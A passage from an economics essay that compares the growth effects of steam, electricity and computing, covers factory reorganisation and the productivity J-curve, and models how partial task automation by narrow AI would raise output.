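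Cost explains much of the delay. Steam power cost £33.5 per horsepower a year in 1760 and £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8.0 by 1870. Early engines ran at low pressure and wasted fuel. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in pre-Watt engines took 12.5 pounds in Watt's, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the best engines of the early twentieth. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers and did not pay in textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine.

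The small figures for steam also fit what economists now believe about British growth overall. In the early 1980s, the standard estimates put GDP growth at 2.7 per cent a year in 1801–30 and total factor productivity growth at 1.3 per cent. Those estimates gave too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry, and corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. The revised figures are 1.6 per cent for GDP and 0.2 per cent for productivity. Most of Britain's growth in those decades came from more hours of work and more capital, so there was little productivity growth for steam to explain.

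### Electricity and computing on the same scale

An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), applied a similar method to all three technologies. Its figures for computing, which include software and communications equipment, come from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. All of the paper's figures measure contributions to the growth of total output, so they differ slightly from the steam figures above.

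| Technology and country | Period | Percentage points of growth a year | As a share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computing, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

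The figure for electricity in the 1920s depends heavily on one estimate. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright compared manufacturing industries and calculated that fitting machines with their own electric motors added 2.4 points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing made up about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts credited electricity with 0.7 points of national growth. Without those 0.7 points, electricity's contribution would be about 0.3 points. Crafts and Woltjer allow less for the same effect and estimate a contribution of 0.37 points, less than half of Crafts's earlier total. Electricity may therefore have added more to growth than computing did before the mid-1990s, or much less, but steam added the least in either case.

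Computing also raised growth sooner. Crafts estimates that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, and that steam did the same in Britain about 80 years after Watt's engine. The microchip dates from 1959, and computing was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–90. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts replies that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. Computing was faster partly because computers fell in price much more quickly than steam power ever did. Electricity took a long time partly because firms had to reorganise their work.

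None of these technologies came close to the more ambitious thresholds for transformative AI. In its best five years, computing added less than two percentage points to annual growth, while going from 3 per cent growth to 30 per cent would require an extra 27 points. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computing's contribution then fell from 1.50 points a year in 1995–2004 to 0.64 in 2004–12, below its level before the boom.

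### Spillovers, alternatives and prices

Growth accounting credits a technology with the income its machines earn and the savings from supplying their services more cheaply. If steam also made other industries more inventive, or let firms gain by clustering in large towns, those benefits, which economists call spillovers, count as productivity growth in the rest of the economy.

The spillovers from early steam were probably small. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the famous textile machines of the period for other sources of power. The historian Gary Hawke found that railways did little to change where British firms located, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals.

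Productivity gains in cotton, wool and iron, the industries that used steam most, added 0.22 percentage points a year to British growth between 1780 and 1860. A rough upper limit for steam's contribution comes from the extreme assumption that it caused all of those gains and the spinning machines caused none. This would raise steam's total for 1830–60 from 0.26 to 0.48 points a year, which is still less than computing added in 1974–90. The spillovers may have been larger after 1860, as better engines gave factories smoother power and steamships cut the cost of trade, but nobody has measured them convincingly.

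The estimates also do not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If nobody had invented railways, investors would have earned a return by putting at least some of the money into canals, houses or foreign bonds. An older method, social saving, therefore counts only the reduction in costs and ignores the extra capital. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, suggests that many economists would expect the truth to lie between the two approaches. For steam in 1850–70, cost reductions account for 0.20 of the 0.38 points, so the choice of method can nearly halve the result. The estimates could also be too low, since a new technology may make other investments worthwhile.

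Finally, American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but no such adjusted prices exist for steam engines or electric motors. If a new computer costs the same as the old one but runs twice as fast, the statisticians record a large fall in price and a large increase in capital. Crafts compared American price figures with those of Britain, which still used traditional methods, and concluded that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution would be about 0.5 points in 1974–90, close to electricity's 0.56 for 1899–1929 and about twice steam's in 1830–60.

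These corrections could change the ranking of electricity and computing. They are much less likely to make steam the main source of British growth before 1830, when Britain had so few steam engines.

### A cluster instead of one machine

Steam contributed little before 1830, so something else must account for most of the industrial revolution. Crafts also estimated the contribution of six "modernised" sectors: cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways. Between 1780 and 1860, they contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78% annual growth in British labour productivity. Of that, 0.34 points came from growth in total factor productivity and the rest from additional capital. Crafts's 2003 estimates for steam average only about 0.11 points a year over the same period, and part of that is already included in the total for the six sectors.

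The modernised sectors depended on several different inventions. Cotton spinners could run their machines on water power, ironmasters had new ways of refining metal, and canals needed no engines. Cotton textiles alone produced about a quarter of the growth in British total factor productivity between 1780 and 1860, according to Crafts and Woltjer.

The pattern was similar in the United States between 1899 and 1941. The sectors built around electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment together produced 38 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity. Electric utilities had the fastest productivity growth of any sector, at 5 per cent a year, but they were too small to supply more than about a twentieth of the national growth.

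Growth accounting cannot assign a share to institutions such as property law, schools or markets, but there is evidence that the causes of British growth were older than the famous machines. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow from 1250 to about 1600, and then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800. They suggest that printing and wider literacy, overseas trade, and farmers' stronger rights to their land may have contributed, but their evidence is about timing and does not show which of these mattered. The timing is also uncertain, with a simple version of their model giving a 73 per cent probability that growth began before 1680. Still, steam can hardly explain two centuries of slow growth before it became important. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that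 the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which matters more for lasting growth than the early gains from any one machine.

The second premise of the argument from precedent should therefore be that a cluster of technologies transformed the British economy, in a society whose institutions helped people to invent and invest. The conclusion about general agents still follows, because every machine in the cluster was narrow. But the history gives little support to the idea that one narrow technology can produce an industrial revolution merely by spreading widely. Narrow AI would have to form its own cluster or add to an existing one.

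### Growth from escaping the limits of land

Bouscasse and colleagues offer a rival account in which one change did have an outsized effect. They argue that much of the faster growth after 1760 came from production depending less on land. In 1560, land supplied almost nine tenths of the energy used in England and Wales, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. The supply of land was fixed, so when the population grew, more people had to share it and each produced less. In 1630, both the population and real wages in England were back at almost exactly their 1300 levels.

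Their model uses the production function

*Y* = *A* *Z*^α *K*^β *L*^(1−α−β)

where *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *A* is productivity. The exponent α measures how much output depends on land: if land increased by 1 per cent, output would rise by α per cent. To estimate it for the period before industrialisation, they used the Black Death, which killed so many people in the late 1340s that the later rise in wages shows how strongly wages depended on the number of workers. After 1760 they relied on rents. Labour and capital were growing quickly, which should have made land scarce and very expensive, yet rents rose only modestly. The model's explanation is that land had become less important.

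On their estimates, α fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860, which means that population growth reduced output per worker much less than before. If the number of workers and the amount of capital both double while the amount of land stays the same, output per worker falls by 31 per cent with α at 0.54, but by only 18 per cent with α at 0.29. In the model, productivity has to grow by 16 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century to explain the rise in wages if α stays constant, but by only 5 per cent a decade if α can fall.

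Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity mainly from wages and population, so applying their exponents to separate estimates of British output is a useful check. For 1830–60, Crafts and Woltjer report annual growth of 2.3 per cent in GDP, 2.9 per cent in capital, 1.1 per cent in labour and 0.1 per cent in land. With the exponents from before 1760, these inputs explain 0.97 points of GDP growth, leaving 1.33 for productivity. With the 1860 exponents, productivity growth is 0.86 points. For 1760–1800, the early exponents give productivity growth of 0.47 points. Taking account of land's declining importance therefore cuts the acceleration in productivity between the two periods by more than half, from 0.86 points to 0.39.

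So the land account passes this test, though its effect is smaller than in the original model. But Crafts and Woltjer find almost the same acceleration in productivity growth, 0.42 points, with a constant exponent for land of only 0.15. The two accounts differ mainly in how tightly land had limited the economy before the acceleration, which cannot be determined from the output figures.

The timing is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on steam engines. British GDP growth rose from about 0.9 per cent a year in 1760–80 to 1.5 per cent in 1780–1800, when steam was still adding about 0.01 percentage points. Yet Bouscasse and colleagues name the coal-fired steam engine as the main reason that land became less important, and *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post that applies their findings to AI, describes output growth, the shift away from land and the rise of steam as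 closely aligned.

Coal use fits the dates better than steam engines do. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, 61 per cent in 1750, 79 per cent in 1800 and 92 per cent in 1850. Steam engines would have used less than a sixth of the coal burned in 1800 even if all of Britain's 35,000 steam horsepower had come from the wasteful engines built before Watt, burning 30 pounds of coal per horsepower an hour for 4,000 hours a year. The rest provided heat for homes and industries, which would otherwise have needed huge areas of woodland. The model cannot show any effect of coal before the 1760s, because it holds α constant until then.

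Trade could also explain the modest rise in rents. Imported cotton and grain grew on other countries' land, so they would have held down English rents even if production still needed as much land as before. The rents show that English land was becoming less of a constraint, but not how much of the change was due to coal, steam or imports.

If the land account is right, Crafts's estimates may omit part of steam's contribution after 1830. They include the income from engines and the savings on power, but not the possibly large spillover to the rest of the economy from easing a limit on its growth. That spillover would not make steam the cause of growth before 1830, and coal for heating would still deserve much of the credit.

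*Explosive growth from substitution* compares labour today to land before coal, as the input that the economy cannot quickly expand. AI could speed up growth by making production depend less on labour, as coal made it depend less on land. The post adds that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s so far, and that labour has far more varied uses than farmland had. Coal could relieve the pressure on land by supplying heat alone, because heat and power were a large part of what people had used land for, but no single task makes up a comparable part of people's work.

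Britain had also only partly escaped its dependence on land by 1860, when α was still 0.29. Its GDP was growing by about 2.4 per cent a year, which was fast for the time but is well within the range of ordinary growth today.

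## Why the gains waited for work to be reorganized

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David attributed much of electricity's forty-year delay in raising American growth to the time manufacturers needed to rebuild their factories and habits around electric power. He suggested that computers were going through something similar. The energy analyst Warren Devine had already traced the change on the factory floor in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), using reports by engineers and factory owners who lived through it.

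### One factory, three ways to drive it

In an American machine shop around 1880, a steam engine turned steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Every shaft turned from morning until night, however few machines were working. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory. Turning the shafts and belts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

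The first change, from 1883 onwards, was to replace the engine with an electric motor and keep everything else, including the way the work was done. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. The owners got cheaper power, because a hydroelectric plant upriver could now supply the mill by wire. Small workshops also saved money, since small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. But for a large factory with a good steam engine, electricity usually cost more.

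In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This system, called group drive, let a department stop its shafts when it had no work, or run at night while the rest of the plant was idle. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so group drive cut total costs by about 1 per cent at most.

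Devine thinks that the indirect benefits of group drive mattered at least as much. Builders no longer had to leave holes in floors and walls for belts. Without these holes, fires spread less easily, and many owners got cheaper fire insurance. A broken shaft stopped one department instead of the whole plant. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings, which would have been very awkward to power by belts from a shaft in the main building.

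The last step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It looked like a poor investment at first because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Driving the machinery accounted for perhaps a twentieth of production costs, so even a large saving there would have done little to lower total costs.

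What unit drive did was raise output. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often found that they produced 20 to 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. If so, the cost of labour and equipment for each product fell by 17 to 23 per cent, which is many times the saving on coal. These reports came from engineering meetings, where some of the speakers sold electrical equipment, so they may well be flattering. Still, the reasons that Devine collected make a large gain believable:

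- Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance.
- With no shafts overhead, cranes could run anywhere in the plant. One speaker in 1895 reckoned that moving work in and out of machines often took longer than cutting it.
- Lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and moving belts no longer kept greasy dust in the air.
- Machines ran at a steadier speed because there were fewer belts to slip, and operators could change the speed without leaving their work.
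- A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts and halting production.

S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

### Thirty years from the idea to the surge

Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the share at more than 80 per cent by 1930.) These figures include all motors, whether they drove a group of machines or a single one. A few manufacturers used unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, before 1900, but Devine concludes that it did not become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War.

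One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that it did not pay to scrap serviceable plants designed for steam or water power. Many firms just added electric motors to the plants they had. The full benefits went mainly to new factories, which firms built in large numbers in the 1920s.

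The machines were another obstacle, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their products for individual motors, and one engineer complained that the machines needed a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines and regional networks had lowered prices.

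Finally, many customers did not know how to benefit from electric motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to help sell a complete system, with higher output as part of the offer.

Productivity rose fast once these obstacles gave way. David and Wright find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital, which had roughly halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by about half in the next ten years. It tended to rise more in industries that had electrified further.

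Those industries had more in common than electricity, though. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had good reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright argue, plausibly, that these changes reinforced one another. If so, it is hard to say what electrification would have achieved alone.

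By the late 1930s British factories were about as fully electrified as American ones, but they gained much less from it. They had caught up quickly because they could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year in 1924–37, compared with 0.6 per cent before 1914. David and Wright suggest that the United States gained more because its managers had more experience of running factories with expensive labour, and its high schools supplied workers who could read, calculate and learn new routines quickly. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no comparable system of technical education replaced them. Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of skills.

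The need to reorganize work does not explain every delay. Devine notes that the earlier move from water power to steam required no comparable changes in factory design, because a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. Steam spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. David's explanation fits better when more of a technology's value depends on doing the work differently.

### Computers in offices

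Robert Solow's joke about computers and productivity statistics described a real puzzle. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989. Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains, others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer, and a third group, including David, expected large gains after a long and costly transition. Firms would need new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and habits, and would waste money on failed experiments. David stressed that success was not guaranteed.

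The gains from computing were delayed partly because computers were scarcer than they seemed. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, note that computers reached their long-run share of American business equipment, about 5 per cent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years earlier the share had been half as large.

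An office that replaced its typewriters with word processors was much like the mill at Taftville. Typists could correct a letter without retyping it, but the same people still handled the same letters. Larger savings depended on deciding which letters, forms and approvals the office could do without.

Sometimes companies had to change how they worked with outsiders. Agrawal and colleagues describe research which found that insurers with their own agents adopted the internet faster than those that relied on independent ones. An independent agent could sell a competitor's policy to a customer whom the insurer had paid to find online. Insurers that relied on these agents had to find a way of working with them that prevented this before they could benefit from the internet.

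Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on individual firms to compare changes in computer spending with changes in productivity over periods of different lengths. The gains were small over one year but much larger over longer periods, peaking after about seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this delay to the time firms needed to change their business processes. Consistent with this, firms that install large planning systems, which manage things like orders, stock and accounts together, almost always spend several times as much on redesign and training as on the hardware and software. In a study with Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that a firm gained more from each of computers, skilled workers and organisational change when it had the other two.

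Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer capital in a firm was associated with about ten dollars of stock-market value. They argue that investors were also valuing things that never appear on a balance sheet, such as trained staff and well-designed procedures. The correlation cannot prove this, because well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons.

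Hospitals are a sharper test because many adopted the same kind of system in places with very different workforces. In a study of electronic medical records by David Dranove and others, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers tended to save money, but only after several years. Hospitals without access to such workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

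The personal computer's versatility may have lengthened the delay. David and Wright argue that manufacturers concentrated on a general-purpose machine that was only loosely connected to its users' tasks. Someone then had to adapt it to each job.

Labour productivity in the United States eventually surged, growing by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but it then grew by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016. The economist Robert Gordon regards the fast decade as a one-off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that productivity growth in the age of electricity and the petrol engine also came in waves. It was fast from 1915 to 1924, slow until 1932, and then fast again, at 2.7 per cent a year from 1933 to 1940. They present this as evidence that a second wave is possible, but do not claim that one must follow. In 1999, David and Wright were even more cautious, warning that a resemblance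 between two growth curves is probably a coincidence and cannot be used to predict the future path of computing.

### A dip that is partly an accounting error

Delays like these are real, but official statistics can exaggerate them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the fact that redesign and training are investments. A firm gives up some output now in order to produce more later, just as it does when it buys a machine. Statisticians record the machine as capital, but they usually miss a better workflow or a more capable workforce. Two errors follow, one after the other:

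1. While firms are investing, the statistics count the hours that people spend on redesign but not the asset they create. Measured productivity falls below true productivity.
2. When the investment pays off, the statistics count the extra output but not the hidden asset that helps to produce it. Measured productivity then grows faster than true productivity.

On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

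An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of output a year, and it uses no other capital. For two years, ten of them redesign the work instead of producing. This creates an asset worth 20 units. From the fourth year, the asset yields 20 per cent, or 4 extra units a year.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Output that statisticians see | Measured productivity | True total factor productivity |
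|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Total factor productivity never changed, although the statistics show a fall of 10 per cent in the second year and a rise of almost 16 per cent in the fourth. In each of the second and third years, the firm produced 90 units of goods and 10 units of redesign. The extra 4 units in the fourth year were an ordinary return on the redesign, which nobody had counted as capital.

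The general formula for the error is

measured growth − true growth = (*r*₂*K*₂/*Y*) × growth of *K*₂ − (*zI*₂/*Y*) × growth of *I*₂

where *Y* is measured output, *K*₂ is the stock of uncounted capital, *r*₂ is what a unit of it earns in a year, *I*₂ is new investment in it and *z* is the price of that investment. At first *I*₂ shoots up from almost nothing, so the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off or falls while the stock is still growing, and measured growth is too high. When both are steady, the error in the growth rate disappears.

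Such errors can be large enough to affect national productivity figures. Companies invested about 80 billion dollars in driverless cars between 2014 and 2017, when hardly anyone could buy one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, if all of this went into creating assets that the statistics missed, the omission would have lowered measured labour productivity growth in the United States by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

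Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden capital behind computers. If a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as evidence of unrecorded investment. By their estimate, this correction puts American total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Most of the adjustment comes from software. The method assumes that share prices accurately reflect what firms own. If investors pay more for a company because it has few competitors, the method will count its market power as useful capital.

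Even if the correction is accurate, it leaves most of the slowdown after 2004 unexplained. The gap between the two measures widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017, whereas labour productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004, which makes the remaining slowdown even larger.

Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998) models growth driven by successive general-purpose technologies. Each new technology is of little use until people have developed enough complementary inputs for it. During this first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall, and the model predicts this slump even if both are measured perfectly. Faster growth begins only in the second phase, and the cycle starts again when another general-purpose technology arrives.

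In a hypothetical example, an old technology produces 100 units of output, and a new one produces 8 units for each complementary input that has been invented. Nobody will switch until there are thirteen inputs, because twelve would yield only 96 units. The first twelve inventions therefore add nothing to output, even though the people who made them could have been producing something else.

The model and the J-curve overlap, since some of the slump would vanish from the figures if statisticians counted the development of each new input as investment. People would still have less to consume while they waited. American manufacturing fits the model's two phases fairly well, with thirty slow years before the boom of the 1920s. But Bekar and colleagues criticise the model for following one technology at a time.

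### The people who did the adapting

People had to see that electric motors made the overhead shafts unnecessary, and then decide how to respond.

| Who | What they did | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Realised that wires could distribute power inside a factory as well as bring it there, and redesigned machine tools around motors | Questioning an arrangement that everyone took for granted, and testing alternatives |
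| Managers | Rearranged machines and jobs, hired and trained staff, and chose when to scrap equipment that still worked | Weighing cost, space, staff and future sales against one another with little to go on |
| Workers | Learned one new routine after another and kept closely linked production lines running | Literacy, arithmetic, reliability and the ability to learn on the job |
| Buyers | Factory owners chose between rival systems, and later shoppers learned to buy online | Judging benefits they had not yet experienced, and changing their habits |

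Buyers could also be slow to adapt. Online sales made up 0.2 per cent of American retail sales in 1999 and took about two decades to approach 10 per cent, partly because retailers had to build a new distribution system and customers had to get used to it.

The first premise of the argument from precedent, that steam engines, electric motors and computers were narrow machines, is true but incomplete. These machines were only half of what transformed the economy. The other half was organisations full of people, who were general agents able to do many kinds of work, deal with unforeseen problems and pursue a goal for years.

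Steam, electricity and computing show what narrow machines achieve when general agents, in these cases people, rebuild the economy around them. Nobody has ever tried using such machines without general agents, so the precedents cannot show what the machines would achieve in that case. They support only the more modest conclusion that AI need not be a general agent to transform the economy, provided that people or something else can do the adapting.

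People will still be there to meet that condition, and the original argument already assumed that they would supply what narrow AI lacks, but they take a long time to do it. American manufacturers had working examples of unit drive before 1900 but got most of the benefit in the 1920s. If the gains from narrow AI are delayed in the same way, it could still change living standards enormously over several generations, but a jump to 30 per cent growth within a few years is much harder to imagine.

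Not every user has to solve the whole problem again. British manufacturers caught up quickly by copying American practice, and Ford deliberately explained his production methods to other firms. General problem-solving seems to matter more to pioneers than to later users. But this has limits. The hospitals were adopting systems that others had already made to work, yet those without skilled people nearby were still losing money after six years.

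Much of the adapting also consisted of limited jobs, such as drawing a floor plan or designing a lathe, and perhaps a collection of narrow systems could have done many of them. We can't tell from history, because people did them all, and a person with a limited job can notice that it is the wrong job. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed power from water wheels on the other side of a canal. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske each proposed to send electricity across to a few large motors, which would turn the usual line shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, thought about how the mill would run once the power arrived. He proposed seventeen smaller motors mounted on the ceiling. They would give off no sparks in the lint-filled air, take up no floor space and keep dirt off the cloth. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

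## How much growth comes from automating only some tasks

A narrow machine takes over only part of the work in an economy, so the growth it can bring depends partly on the work left to people. Economists study this by treating production as many tasks, such as spinning yarn, checking invoices or laying bricks, and automation as moving a task from people to machines.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only opinion essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the whole economy may only double in size, because essays cannot replace buildings. Construction is then a bottleneck task, which means that it limits output because nobody has automated it and other tasks cannot replace it.

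How much bottlenecks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written σ. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. When σ is 1, the extra use offsets the lower price, and each task keeps its share of total spending. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share on the task that gets cheaper. When σ is zero, they need tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one steering wheel.

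*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, a value that comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so 0.5 is reasonable but far from settled.

### Why growth stayed steady

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny and the steam engine to electricity and computer chips. If automation speeds up growth, growth should have kept accelerating over those two centuries.

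The economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model makes exactly that prediction. In its simplest form, output is

*Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and α reflects the share and importance of the tasks that machines perform. Output per worker grows in the long run at *g*/(1−α), where *g* is the growth rate of *A*. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output goes into more machines, and those machines raise output again. The more tasks machines can do, the stronger this effect becomes. If *g* is 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent when α is one third and by 3 per cent when α is two thirds. Capital's share of national income, which equals α, should rise too. Yet both the growth rate and capital's share were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

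Zeira's formula implies an elasticity of 1, so automated tasks keep their share of spending however cheap they become. Aghion and colleagues assume an elasticity below 1. In their model, one unit of capital does one unit of an automated task, and one unit of labour does one unit of any other task. Automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines accumulate, automated tasks become cheaper and their share of spending falls.

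The second effect is a version of Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. As farming and later manufacturing became far more productive, their shares of GDP fell, while the shares of many services that improved slowly rose. Growth therefore came to depend increasingly on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

The two effects can balance. If the economy automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate, and capital's share can stay well below 100 per cent even when machines do nearly everything. Automation can therefore be very important even when growth is steady, because the economy may need continual automation to keep growing at the same pace.

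Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. The estimate assumes that machines and people would still have improved at their actual rates.

They argue that a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. But if machines keep improving at the same tasks, bottlenecks elsewhere soon limit the benefit. Most growth came from using these fast-improving machines for more tasks.

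The figure of 87 per cent is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year. They call this step heroic and warn that their numbers may change. But the underlying argument does not depend on a precise figure. A narrow AI system that keeps improving at one small part of the economy's work will soon add little to growth, whereas a growing collection of systems that keeps taking on new tasks could add much more.

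### A worked example

Suppose that an economy has a great many equally important tasks, that people do all of them, and that each task gets one unit of labour and produces one unit of output. If σ is 0.5, the economy's total output is

*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*y*)

where *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. This kind of average, called a harmonic mean, depends heavily on the smallest amounts. Now let machines take over a share *b* of the tasks, which they perform free and without limit, while all the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks.

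1. For the automated tasks, *y* is infinite, so 1/*y* is zero and they add nothing to the average.
2. The same workers now cover only a share 1−*b* of the tasks. Each remaining task gets 1/(1−*b*) units of labour, so its 1/*y* is 1−*b*.
3. The average over all tasks is (1−*b*) × (1−*b*), and output is therefore 1/(1−*b*)².

If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the scarcest task limits output. The scarcest tasks are those people still do, so output equals the labour in each of them, which is 1/(1−*b*). For any σ below 1, output is (1−*b*) raised to the power −1/(1−σ).

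| Share of tasks automated | Output when σ is 0.5 | Output when σ is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 68% | about 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by about a quarter at most, even if the machines are perfect and cost nothing. Automating later tenths raises output by far more, because all the workers can concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks that still limit output.

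Most of the gain does not depend on unlimited output. If machines multiplied the output of half the tasks by only ten, total output would still rise 3.3-fold, compared with fourfold for unlimited machines. The share of spending that goes to those tasks would fall from a half to a sixth, an example of Baumol's effect. But AI also needs chips, buildings and electricity, and whatever the economy spends on them is not available for anything else.

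Whether replaced workers move to other tasks matters much more. If they found nothing else to do, automating half the tasks would only double output with σ at 0.5, and would not raise it at all with σ at zero. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the three papers above. AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent.

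In the worked example, output rises by the same 19 per cent if σ is 0.2 and nobody changes jobs. If the replaced workers do change jobs, output rises to 2.4 times its original level, and to four times if σ is also 0.5. Machines do half of the work perfectly in all of these cases, so the results differ only because of the assumptions about the other half.

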